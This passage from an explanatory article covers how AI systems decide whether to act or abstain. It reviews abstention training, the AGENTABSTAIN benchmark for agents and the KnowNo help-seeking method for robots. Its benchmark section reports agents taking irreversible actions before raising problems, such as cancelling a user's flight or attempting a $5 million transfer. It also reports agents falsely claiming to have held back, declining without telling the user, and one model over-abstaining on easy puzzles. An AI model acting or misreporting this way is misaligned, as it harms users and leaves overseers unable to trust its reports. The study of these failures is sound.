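| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
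| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much without the other. This may partly explain why models ignored the penalty in some of the other experiments, although some of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested were reasoning models.

Training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to read off the accuracy and compare the expected costs. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on. But when they removed the accuracy figures, it made up its own and its score fell to about 84%, so it still needed to be given an estimate of its chances.

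Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for errors, and each penalty produced a different pattern of abstention. At one point in training, a model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles before its behavior stabilized. However, a penalty fixed during training gives a model only one level of caution, and an agent needs more caution when deleting a database than when renaming a file.

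Moon tried to teach a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, but it did not do so reliably. Trained at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold unseen in training. At 75% it answered 1%. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. The model chose which questions to answer no better than a version trained on another model's results, so Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are generally hard rather than what it knew itself. Training at four thresholds made it respond more consistently, but the added sentence still undid its caution.

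### Agents that should stop

In these experiments, researchers told the models that they could decline, but during ordinary work an agent has to notice for itself that it should stop. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was sound, and the other had a single change that gave the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a legal document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. The agent should report the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

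An agent passed a pair only if it acted on the sound task and abstained on the other, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of the 17 models passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The average hides large differences between models:

| | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
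|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

Most of the reasons to stop had little to do with the agent's own abilities. Missing details, contradictory instructions and conflicting records would be a problem for any agent. The category closest to self-knowledge was the one in which the agent lacked a tool it needed, which it could find out just by reading a list. This category was also the easiest. The models passed 67% of its pairs on average, compared with 28% of those with conflicting records. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised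 the missing tool every time in the pairs where they had handled the sound task correctly.

The agents were no more cautious when their actions would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Under the rule for when to act, an action that is hard to undo has a larger L, so it needs a higher chance of success. The agents don't seem to have made this adjustment, like the models that ignored the penalty for a wrong answer.

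More information would not have prevented many of these failures. Some of the reasons to stop appeared only in the result of a tool call. In 74% of the failures in these categories, the agent carried on after receiving that result.

Some agents acted first and refused afterwards. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the problem, which left the user with no flight. In other runs, three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. An agent that acts and then claims to have held back is especially dangerous, because the user may not check for damage. Agents made this false claim in 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, but GPT-5.1 did so in about 10% of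 its runs on tasks that involved changing something.

The scores somewhat understate how often the agents held back. In another 17.8% of the runs, the agent did not take the harmful action but never told the user it was declining. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures. Declining silently does no direct damage, but the user may believe the job is done.

### Robots that ask for help

If an agent doesn't reliably apply a threshold to its own confidence, a separate program can do it instead. Ren, Dixit and colleagues built such a program, KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model (*Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023). In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one and a metal one that could start a fire.

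KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a cut-off. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect 400 example situations, mark the correct option in each, and record the probability that the model gave it. If they want the robot to choose correctly at least 85% of the time, they set the cut-off at a level that the correct option reached in 341 of the 400 examples, or just over 85%. They then lower it a little in case the examples were unusually easy. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both options pass, so the robot asks the user which one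 to choose. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.90, only that option would pass and the robot would go ahead.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off is set from the scores the model gave to correct options in the past. If the model is poor at telling correct options from wrong ones, more wrong options pass the cut-off and the robot asks for help more often. In experiments with simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rate with 10% to 24% less human help than other methods.

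KnowNo guarantees only that the robot will choose the right step, and only if new situations resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. The robot might still choose the right bowl and then drop it, a kind of failure that systems like VLAConf try to predict. KnowNo also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so whoever sets the success level has to consider how serious an error could be. A level that is fine for choosing a drink may be far too low when a mistake could put metal in a microwave.

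A later method brings the costs back in, for software agents that can pass a task to a more capable one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the cost of asking now with the cost of finishing alone. Suppose the helper is right with probability q, asking costs h, an error costs L, and the agent would spend r on the rest of the work. It should ask when its own chance of success is below

q − h/L + r/L

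If the helper is right 95% of the time and asking is a tenth as bad as an error, an agent with no work left to do should ask when its own chance of being right is below 85%. If doing the remaining work would be a twentieth as bad as an error, the threshold rises to 90%, because asking now would save that work. With a helper that is right only 60% of the time, the thresholds fall to 50% and 55%. The agent therefore needs to know its helper's limits as well as its own to decide when to ask.
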